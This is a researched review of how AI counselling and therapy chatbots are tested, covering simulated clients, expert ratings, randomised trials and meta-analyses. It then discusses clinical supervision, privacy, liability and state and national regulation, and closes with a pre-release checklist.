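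Du and colleagues' warning about "hyper-cooperative" clients applies to these tests too, partly because of their design. *Ψ-Arena* instructs its clients to open up to the counsellor, then describe the deeper causes of their distress, and finally explore solutions. A client who follows this script will seem to make progress with almost any counsellor. Each client's profile also gives a clear account of the problem, whereas many people see a counsellor because they can't yet explain what is wrong. Developers also train language models to answer questions helpfully and in full sentences, and the models tend to do this even when playing someone who wouldn't.

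Two psychology professionals rated CARE-Bench's simulated clients 5.85 out of 7 for authenticity, but only 3.83 for challenging the counsellor. Adding the expert rules raised the second score only to 4.08. A real client may also send a three-word message and then not reply for a week. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) warns that standard tests may not match the language, behaviour and culture of the people who use a product. A model that fails with a cooperative client will probably fail with a difficult one too, so simulated clients are good for finding faults, but success with them is much weaker evidence that a model helps people.

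### Expert ratings of transcripts

Experts can notice mistakes that a model judge overlooks. In CounselBench, an earlier test, experts judged single replies to real clients' questions. Wang and colleagues object that a single reply can't show how a counsellor builds trust or adapts over a conversation, so they had two psychologists rate 100 full conversations from CARE-Bench.

| Scale | Psychologists' average | GPT-4o's average |
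|---|---|---|
| Working relationship (1 to 5) | 3.60 | 3.58 |
| Empathy (−3 to 3) | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| Counselling skill (1 to 5) | 3.82 | 3.78 |

The psychologists rated the models' skill at creating a supportive atmosphere highest (4.09) and their skill at helping the client change lowest (3.60).

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the models understand clients' feelings better than they respond to them emotionally. The psychologists' scores of 1.64 for cognitive empathy and 1.63 for emotional empathy hardly support this, and GPT-4o's scores differed by only 0.07.

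An average rating can also hide rare dangerous replies, so developers should ask experts to count unsafe replies as well as rate quality. In a study of general medical advice, 16 physicians reviewed 888 chatbot answers. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), they judged 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's to be unsafe. The questions covered internal medicine, women's health and children's health, so counselling replies would need a separate count.

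The result also depends on what the experts look for. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 2,207 messages that a generative version of Woebot wrote during a trial. None gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question, so the researchers report 100% success. But when one participant typed only that they were "hungover", Woebot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers noted that this reply was undesirable, but it broke none of the rules they were scoring.

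WundtGPT's small evaluation used only ratings of this kind. A reader can judge whether a reply seems helpful, but can't tell from it how the client is doing a month later.

### Four trials with people

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who uses the model. The groups should therefore be similar at the start, so a later difference between them is more likely to be due to the model.

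Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested their own chatbot, Therabot, and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Campellone and colleagues compared a generative version of Woebot with the older rule-based one. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026), Kuta, Novak and colleagues tested ChatMind, which follows solution-focused therapy. In this therapy, the client sets a goal and looks for small steps towards it. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (2026), McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues tested Limbic Care, a self-help app from the company behind the intake tool Limbic Access.

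| | Therabot | Woebot | ChatMind | Limbic Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 210 with clinical symptoms | 160 adults | 185 recruited, 147 analysed | 540 with raised symptoms |
| Comparison | Waiting list | Rule-based Woebot | ChatGPT, or questionnaires only | CBT workbook |
| Length | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Extra fall in depression score (PHQ-9, 0–27) | 3.5 points | Not measured | 2.7 against questionnaires, 0.2 against ChatGPT | None |
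| Safety | Staff stepped in 15 times | No serious events | No adverse events reported | No serious events |
| Link to the developer | Developers ran the trial | All authors worked for the developer | Recruited partly through a sister app | Developer ran the trial |

### Better than waiting

Therabot has the most impressive result. The 210 participants in its trial had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and only seven dropped out. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that depression scores fell by 6.13 points among Therabot users and 2.63 points among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot.

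Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives a headline figure of a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms among Therabot users. This figure doesn't subtract the improvement among people on the waiting list, who didn't have Therabot. Over the first four weeks, they improved more than 40% as much as Therabot users did, probably because people tend to join trials when they feel particularly bad and many then recover somewhat anyway.

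Even the remaining 3.5 points may not all be due to the conversations. Participants knew which group they were in, so Therabot users could expect to improve, while those on the waiting list knew that their treatment hadn't started. Therabot also prompted its users every day.

The trial can't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, because nobody in it was assigned to one. Users rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist, but the outpatient ratings came from other research, and people can rate the relationship highly without recovering.

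To test whether the model works as well as a therapist, researchers would have to assign people to one or the other and decide in advance how much worse the model could do and still count as equivalent. Suppose they allow a difference of two points on the PHQ-9 and scores vary as much as in Kuta and colleagues' trial. To have an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if the two are equal, they would need about 130 people per group to finish the trial. If more than a third dropped out, as in that trial, they would have to start with over 200 per group.

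Staff in the Therabot trial read the chatbot's messages after it sent them, and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The results may therefore not hold for an unsupervised chatbot.

### What special training adds

Kuta and colleagues tested whether ChatMind, a chatbot designed for therapy, helps people more than ordinary ChatGPT does. They told one group to use ChatMind three times a week. A second group talked to ChatGPT equally often about whatever was bothering them, and a third only filled in questionnaires.

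Compared with the questionnaire group, ChatMind users' depression scores fell by an extra 2.67 points, which is an effect size of 0.47. This kind of effect size, *Cohen's d*, divides the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary:

d = difference in points / standard deviation = 2.67 / 5.7 = 0.47

A 2.67-point improvement on the PHQ-9 is roughly equivalent to three of the nine symptoms each becoming one step less frequent, such as from "more than half the days" to "several days". The average benefit fell short of the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest clinically meaningful difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 4.7 points, so the true benefit could be negligible or clearly worthwhile. There was no significant effect on a second depression questionnaire or on the anxiety and wellbeing questionnaires.

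ChatGPT users improved almost as much, by an extra 2.47 points, so the trial gives no good evidence that ChatMind's therapeutic design added anything. It doesn't prove that the two are equal either, because the confidence interval ranges from ChatMind being 2.6 points better to 2.2 points worse.

Only 39% of ChatMind users completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT users. Kuta and colleagues suggest that needing a promotional code and the rigid session format put people off. If so, a better app might have beaten ChatGPT, but low completion is still a real disadvantage for a therapy. Only 60% to 65% of each group completed the final survey, though elsewhere the paper reports that 52% of all participants dropped out. Those who stayed were more positive about AI from the start.

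The Woebot trial tested what generative text adds by comparing a generative version of the product with an otherwise similar rule-based one. Users confirmed 98% of the time that the generative version had understood their problem, compared with 69% for the rule-based version. Yet both groups rated their bond with Woebot 3.9 out of 5, and their satisfaction was nearly the same. Two weeks may be too short for better understanding to affect the bond. Users may also have confirmed some summaries out of politeness, as one user answered "pretty much" to a Woebot reply printed in the paper.

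### More use without more improvement

McFadyen and colleagues gave both groups the same course in cognitive behavioural therapy, one through conversation in the Limbic Care app and the other through a digital workbook. App users opened their material 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes on it, while workbook users opened theirs 3.9 times and spent 16 minutes. About 83% of each group completed the final survey.

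Depression scores fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook. Anxiety fell slightly more with the workbook, but the difference wasn't significant. This result matters for developers who use time in the app as a sign of benefit.

Perhaps neither group did enough for the method to matter, since sixty-one minutes over six weeks is about the length of one therapy session. Or the material itself may have helped both groups equally. Most participants might also have improved anyway, and the trial can't rule this out because it had no waiting-list group.

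McFadyen and colleagues argue against the last explanation because the improvement was larger than is typical for people on waiting lists. But people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved by 2.63 points in four weeks, which is almost the same amount. The comparison is rough because the Therabot participants had more severe symptoms and so more room to recover, but it does weaken the argument.

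The researchers also found that people who used the app's guided sessions more had larger improvements in anxiety. These people chose to do the sessions, and may have been more motivated or already recovering. To find out whether the sessions helped, the researchers would have to assign people to them at random.

In another trial, So (2026) added AI support to an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy and found that it raised the odds of taking part each week by 23%. At follow-up, only the group with AI support had a significantly smaller share of people scoring at least 10 on the PHQ-9 than the control group. This doesn't establish that the support improved the course, because the versions with and without it were each compared with the control group, not with each other.

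### What the trials can't show about safety

The absence of serious events is reassuring only for people like the participants, and a public app will have many users of the kinds these studies excluded. The Woebot trial excluded anyone with a suicide plan or a suicide attempt in the past year, and the Limbic trial excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves. Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment.

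Small studies can also miss rare serious events. If none of 322 Limbic Care users has a serious event, the true rate could still be nearly one in 100. If none of the 81 people who used generative Woebot has one, the rate could still be almost four in 100.

### Pooling the trials

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations in favour of the chatbots, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59. An effect of 0.30 is about 1.7 points on the PHQ-9, based on the standard deviation in Kuta and colleagues' trial.

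Effects varied widely around the average. Zhang and colleagues' *prediction interval*, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, runs from −0.85 to 1.67. A new chatbot could therefore help considerably, have no effect or do harm. The trials also had very different aims. Some measured students' anxiety about speaking English or patients' anxiety before surgery. None of the trials had a low risk of bias.

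The reported 6,314 participants can't all be different people, because the 26 studies in the wider review had only 5,469 participants in total. The researchers may have counted some people once for each outcome.

Chatbots designed mainly for company or emotional support had an average effect of 0.77, while those designed for specific tasks had almost none. This may mean that supportive conversation helps, but with so few trials, the difference could also come from the people studied or the problems they had.

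SmarterArticles reports that a larger analysis from March 2026, by Sohn and colleagues, found similar average effects: 0.31 for depression, across 38 trials and 7,401 people, and 0.28 for anxiety. They judged 35 of their 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, mainly because participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms*, however, found an effect of 0.40 for depression but practically none for anxiety.

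Few of these trials followed people for long. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 review by Zhong and colleagues that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months. Many of the chatbots in that review were older systems, so longer trials of current models might have different results.

### Where the 16% figure comes from

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* also makes the widely repeated claim that only 16% of chatbot interventions using language models have undergone rigorous clinical efficacy testing. SmarterArticles traces the figure to a 2025 review by Hua and colleagues in *World Psychiatry*, which covered 160 studies from 2020 to 2024. The reviewers sorted the studies by what they tested: whether a chatbot worked technically, whether people would use it, or whether symptoms improved. Among studies of chatbots built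 on language models, 16% tested whether symptoms improved, compared with 47% of all the studies, including those of older rule-based systems.

Hua and colleagues therefore counted published studies, not products, so ten papers about one chatbot count ten times and an app that nobody has studied isn't counted. SmarterArticles argues that the share of tested products must be even lower than 16%. This is plausible given how many untested apps are on sale, but the share can't be calculated from the review. A study counts as efficacy testing even if it finds that the chatbot didn't work, so the 16% isn't a success rate. The review only covers studies up to 2024, before any of the four trials above appeared in a journal.

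The same paper gives a second figure of 16%, from Gaus and colleagues' review of 132 studies. This is the share of studies with client-facing systems that checked the model's output for potentially harmful replies. Only 18% had a procedure for detecting acute risks such as self-harm.

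## Supervision, privacy and law before release

Trial results such as Therabot's may not hold without the same supervision. Before releasing a counselling model, a developer therefore has to decide who may use it, who monitors it, what it must never do alone and who is responsible if it causes harm.

The answers to questions about supervision, privacy and law depend largely on whether the model drafts replies for a counsellor, talks to clients while clinicians monitor it, or talks to them alone. Suppose a service holds 1,000 conversations of 20 minutes a week, and a clinician takes five minutes to read a transcript. Monitoring every conversation live, one at a time, would take about 333 hours of clinicians' time a week, and reading every transcript would take about 83.

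| Arrangement | Staff time per week | Errors that reach the client |
|---|---|---|
| Model drafts, counsellor sends | Up to 333 hours, less if counsellors handle several chats at once | Plausible but poor drafts that a busy counsellor approves |
| Model talks, clinicians read everything | 83 hours | Bad replies, which clinicians find only afterwards |
| Model talks, clinicians read the tenth that software flags | 8 hours | The same, plus bad replies in conversations nobody reads |
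| Model talks alone | None | Every bad reply that automatic checks miss |

### Drafting for a counsellor

Sahar, an Israeli suicide-prevention chat line, handles more than 50,000 chats a year in Hebrew and Arabic. Its counsellors are trained volunteers, and clinicians on each shift monitor the chats and advise the volunteers. *CARE* (Astrin, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Counselor-Aligned Response Engine", unrelated to the CARE reward method or CARE-Bench, that suggests replies to these volunteers. The volunteer decides what to send and remains responsible for it.

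The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on 800 chats in each language that volunteers had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for effectiveness. The volunteers were rating their own chats, so the clients may have seen them differently. Selecting for high ratings probably also removed many chats in which the volunteer couldn't calm the client, and a good suggestion would be most useful in those chats.

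To test the engine, Astrin and colleagues used software to sort its replies into four types: reflecting, prompting the person to say more, suggesting something, or neutral. The type matched the human counsellor's 53% of the time in Hebrew and 74% in Arabic, better than three open models without the extra training. However, a different type of reply may be just as good, and the sorting software made mistakes. The researchers did not try the engine in live chats or measure whether it saves time.

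The printed prompt tells the model to suggest a professional or the emergency services if someone mentions self-harm, but it doesn't tell the model to ask about suicide, and that gap matters on a suicide line. If a client writes that they just want everything to go quiet, the model might draft a warm reflection that leaves the question out. A volunteer with one chat open would probably notice the omission, but one with four might send the draft unchanged. If a service uses the time saved by drafting to give each volunteer more chats, it weakens the check that makes drafting safe.

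A model can also help without writing to clients. In *From "Help" to Helpful*, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026) had models write subject lines for counselling emails so that counsellors could see which were urgent. Errors still matter, because an email labelled "Question about teenage behaviour" may wait longer than one labelled "Worried about self-harming daughter".

### Talking under clinical monitoring

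Limbic, which makes Limbic Access and Limbic Care, now offers a service in the United States called Unpacked, in which a voice model delivers 20-minute cognitive behavioural therapy sessions by telephone to people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for those over 65. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* reports that a clinician remains responsible for each patient, reviews progress and session content, receives safety alerts and can take over.

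*Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes the safeguards. Software screens each message from the client and sends anyone at risk to a human, and further checks run on the model's reply before the client hears it. Unpacked excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail people over 80. But someone can become suicidal after enrolling, so the service still depends on detecting suicide risk.

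Its risk detector has an F1 score of 0.69. This score combines *recall*, another name for sensitivity, with *precision*, another name for positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that catches 90% of risky messages, with 56% of its alerts correct, has an F1 score of 0.69. A detector that catches 56% of them, with 90% of its alerts correct, has the same score but misses 44 in every 100 risky messages instead of 10. A developer should therefore publish recall, the share of risky messages that the detector catches.

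Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed monitoring at a meeting in November 2025. According to the official summary, the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), one speaker warned that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts. A committee member asked how to stop companies from claiming to have a "human in the loop" while employing too few people. The chief executive of an app company replied that rules should require enough licensed staff for the number of users and hold licence holders accountable when they can't cope.

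Limbic employs Unpacked's clinicians, and its chief executive says the approach lets the company "massively increase" the number of patients it supports. Supporting more patients is the main attraction of monitoring, but it also gives the company a reason to overload its clinicians. Monitoring isn't necessarily cheap. The Peterson Health Technology Institute told the committee that tools combining software with human care raised overall spending, whereas self-guided tools generally saved money.

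### Talking alone

An app that no clinician supervises has to rely on automatic checks and warnings to users. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes the app Ash, told the committee that Ash repeatedly tells users it can't diagnose and isn't a substitute for professional care. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a US health research centre, doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed such warnings. She added that a user's mild problem can quickly become a crisis.

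The FDA committee concluded that AI could not yet reliably rule out other conditions, judge severity or detect suicidality. A developer could reasonably conclude from this that the model should never, on its own, diagnose a client, decide that a client is not at risk, or decide that a client no longer needs care. It should also never change a client's medication alone. The model can still act in an emergency, for instance by urging someone to call for help, because waiting for a clinician could be more dangerous.

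### Who answers for harm

When a model drafts messages, the counsellor who sends one is responsible for it, at least under Sahar's rules. This is clear, but rather hard on a volunteer who trusted a tool the organisation supplied. If a clinician only monitors the model's conversations, they may never have read the harmful reply they are responsible for.

The committee's speakers disagreed about liability. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped develop Therabot, thought developers should be primarily responsible when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health company Verily said that in practice the organisation deploying a tool usually bears the liability. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen worried that a company could use FDA authorisation to defend itself against claims by injured clients.

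Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that many US states had considered bills on liability for harm from AI tools, but none had passed one in 2026 as of the report's publication in July. The lawsuits over deaths may settle who is liable before legislation does. Until then, a clinic and its supplier should decide in their contract who pays for what.

### What a client tells an app

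In the United States, two legal protections cover what a client tells a therapist. Since the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *Jaffee v. Redmond*, federal courts have generally refused to make licensed therapists reveal what clients said in treatment. The health-privacy law HIPAA restricts what providers, insurers and their contractors may do with records. Both protections have exceptions, and a therapist may have to break confidence if someone is in danger.

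An app sold directly to the public usually falls outside both. A woman who describes her drinking to Unpacked is talking to a licensed provider, so HIPAA should apply. If she types the same words into a general chatbot, she is protected mostly by the company's privacy policy and general consumer law. She may not notice the difference, since the replies sound sympathetic in both cases.

Several cases show what can go wrong:

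- *Leaks.* In 2020, a hacker who had stolen records from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, blackmailed patients individually. These were therapists' notes, and a full transcript could reveal more.
- *Sharing.* In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, required the online counselling company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million. The FTC alleged that it had shared clients' data with advertisers after promising to keep it private.
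- *Retention and court orders.* In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because of a copyright lawsuit brought by the *New York Times*. The order to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later told OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

A court can override a service's promise to delete conversations, even when the users have no part in the dispute, as in the ChatGPT copyright case. The surest protection is therefore not to store conversations, but this conflicts with supervision, because a clinician can't review a conversation that wasn't stored. A service could keep full transcripts for a short, stated period and afterwards keep only what the clinical record needs.

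Running the model on the service's own computers also keeps conversations away from an outside AI company, but doesn't protect them from a hacker or a court. Astrin and colleagues ran their engine this way, so they couldn't compare it with models such as GPT-4o or Claude. They also used software to remove identifying details from the training chats. Qiu and Lan knew of no software that could do this reliably for counselling text, so a developer should have people check a sample.

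### The FDA's position

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition, so regulation depends largely on the maker's claims. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a low-risk app that claims to help people manage stress can avoid device rules, but one that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder can't, even if both use the same model. According to the guidance, being covered by the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

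The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) separately covers tools for health professionals. Software can be exempt from device rules if, among other conditions, the professional can check the basis for its recommendations and doesn't have to rely on them. A tool that lists possible diagnoses for a psychiatrist to review might qualify, but a chatbot that advises clients can't. The FDA still oversees software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, so it would probably also oversee software that warns of imminent suicide.

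At the November 2025 meeting, the FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical language-model therapy that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. The advisers thought it could widen access, but wanted trials that counted missed safety events and used a stronger comparison than a waiting list. They considered sale without a prescription much riskier, especially if the device also diagnosed people. For anyone aged 21 or under, they wanted large, separate trials and continuous clinical oversight.

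The FDA hasn't authorised any generative AI product for mental health, as far as public records show. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a tracker run by an app company, found none among the 1,614 authorised AI devices counted on 29 September 2026. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes a diabetes app in which a fixed algorithm sets the insulin dose and the language model only handles the conversation. Counselling is hard to divide this way because the treatment is delivered through the conversation itself.

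In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. Its discussion paper suggests judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). These criteria fit the comparison between models that draft, models that monitor and models that talk to people alone, but the discussion paper isn't a rule.

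Unpacked reached clients through the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, which lets the agency choose not to enforce the requirement for prior authorisation while a company collects data from patients. The device must support clinician-supervised care and must not pose a potential serious risk. Innolitics concludes that the FDA has found the clinical evidence for Unpacked sufficient, but the pilot requires only adequate safety and a "reasonable expectation" of benefit. The FDA may also waive its rules on informed consent and ethics review, so a clinic should find out whether patients know they are helping to test the device.

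### Laws by place

Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, passed in August 2025, is one of the strictest laws on AI therapy. It reserves therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for administration and supplementary support but not to make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. A service like Unpacked would probably be illegal there, even with a clinician monitoring it. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) reports that five more states, including Colorado and Maine, have since joined Illinois and Nevada in restricting AI therapy.

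California and New York regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), California requires disclosure that the chatbot isn't human, a protocol for crises and extra protection for minors. New York requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts and a reminder that the chatbot isn't human at the start of each interaction and every three hours, according to the National Law Review.

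| Place | Main approach | Whom or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US (FDA) | Authorisation for products intended to diagnose or treat | Wellness apps and general chatbots without medical claims |
| Illinois | Ban on AI therapy | Peer support and religious counselling |
| Nevada | Ban on AI built or presented as professional mental-health care | General chatbots that make no such claim |
| Utah | Disclosure, with limits on advertising and sharing data | Chatbots that don't resemble or claim to offer therapy |
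| California, New York | Disclosure and crisis protocols for companions | Customer-service bots and similar tools |
| European Union | Disclosure for chatbots; certification for medical devices | Certification doesn't cover apps without a medical purpose |
| Britain | Certification for medical devices | Apps without a medical purpose |
| China | Registration and safety assessment for many public chatbots | Tools that an organisation uses only internally |

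Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots, HB 452, sets conditions for offering them and doesn't ban them. But MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* groups Utah with Illinois and Nevada as states that prohibit independent therapy by AI.

Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that the European Union reached a political agreement to simplify parts of its AI Act shortly before most of the Act was due to take effect in August 2026. Developers should therefore work from the amended text. European data-protection law also gives health information special protection, whether or not the app counts as a medical device.

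Limbic holds a Class IIa medical-device certificate, the first for a mental-health AI product in Britain. Britain couldn't easily copy Illinois's licence requirement, because it has no general licence for therapists and the titles "counsellor" and "psychotherapist" are not legally protected.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike chatbots in December 2025. Under the draft, a human would have to take over the conversation when a user expressed an intention to die by suicide. Few of the companion apps described earlier could do this without hiring many more staff.

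General consumer law can apply to products that medical-device rules don't cover. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The FTC uses such orders to collect information, without accusing the companies of breaking the law.

The American Psychological Association advised the public in November 2025 not to use chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for a qualified professional. At the FDA meeting, its representative Vaile Wright called for a public list of authorised products so that people could tell them apart from unregulated ones. The association's guidance for clinicians, *Discussing AI use in therapy*, covers how to raise the subject with patients.

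### Restriction or access

Supporters of restriction argue that therapy is a licensed profession because a client in distress is badly placed to judge whether advice is sound. Clients also usually can't complain to a professional body about an app. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), from the state's licensing department, presents the ban as protection from unregulated products. Another argument concerns fairness, as the FDA's advisers feared that poorer people would get chatbots while others continued to see human therapists.

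Supporters of access reply that many people currently get no professional care. Unpacked works on a landline, so it can reach an older person without a smartphone or a therapist nearby. Jacobson warned the committee against rigid or prescription-only rules when people already use general chatbots without oversight. The National Law Review notes that a digital coach may be enough for some people, while others need a licensed clinician to provide or oversee their care.

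Much of the disagreement over bans on AI therapists is about what people do when they can't use one. A ban protects people who find a human therapist instead, but it may move others from a product with some clinical safeguards to a general chatbot that the ban doesn't cover. Researchers could test this by comparing therapy appointments, emergency visits and chatbot use in states before and after their bans took effect.

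For now, the case for restriction is strongest where a mistake could be fatal or where a model makes clinical decisions alone. It is weaker for supervised tools that treat milder problems. A law that bans both kinds of use gives developers little reason to pay for supervision.

### A release checklist

| Before release | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The right people can use it | A test in which people who should be excluded try to sign up, with a count of how many get through and where the others are sent |
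| It detects danger | Recall on clinician-labelled conversations, including indirect hints, reported separately for each language and age group |
| Someone responds | Response times to test alerts at the busiest hour and at night, with the number of clients per clinician |
| Supervisors notice mistakes | The share of deliberately planted errors that they catch during a normal workload |
| It stays within its role | Transcripts in which testers push it to diagnose, change medication or declare someone safe, reviewed by clinicians |
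| It helps | A randomised trial with the intended clients, an active comparison and follow-up after use ends |
| Conversations stay private | A map of every company that receives the data, and a search confirming that a deleted test account is gone from each |
| It is legal where clients live | Written legal advice for each place, checked against the app's actual advertisements |
| Someone answers for harm | A signed contract and an insurance policy that name the responsible parties |
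| Updates don't undo the safeguards | Results of the same safety tests on the new model, and a successful rehearsal of switching back to the old one |
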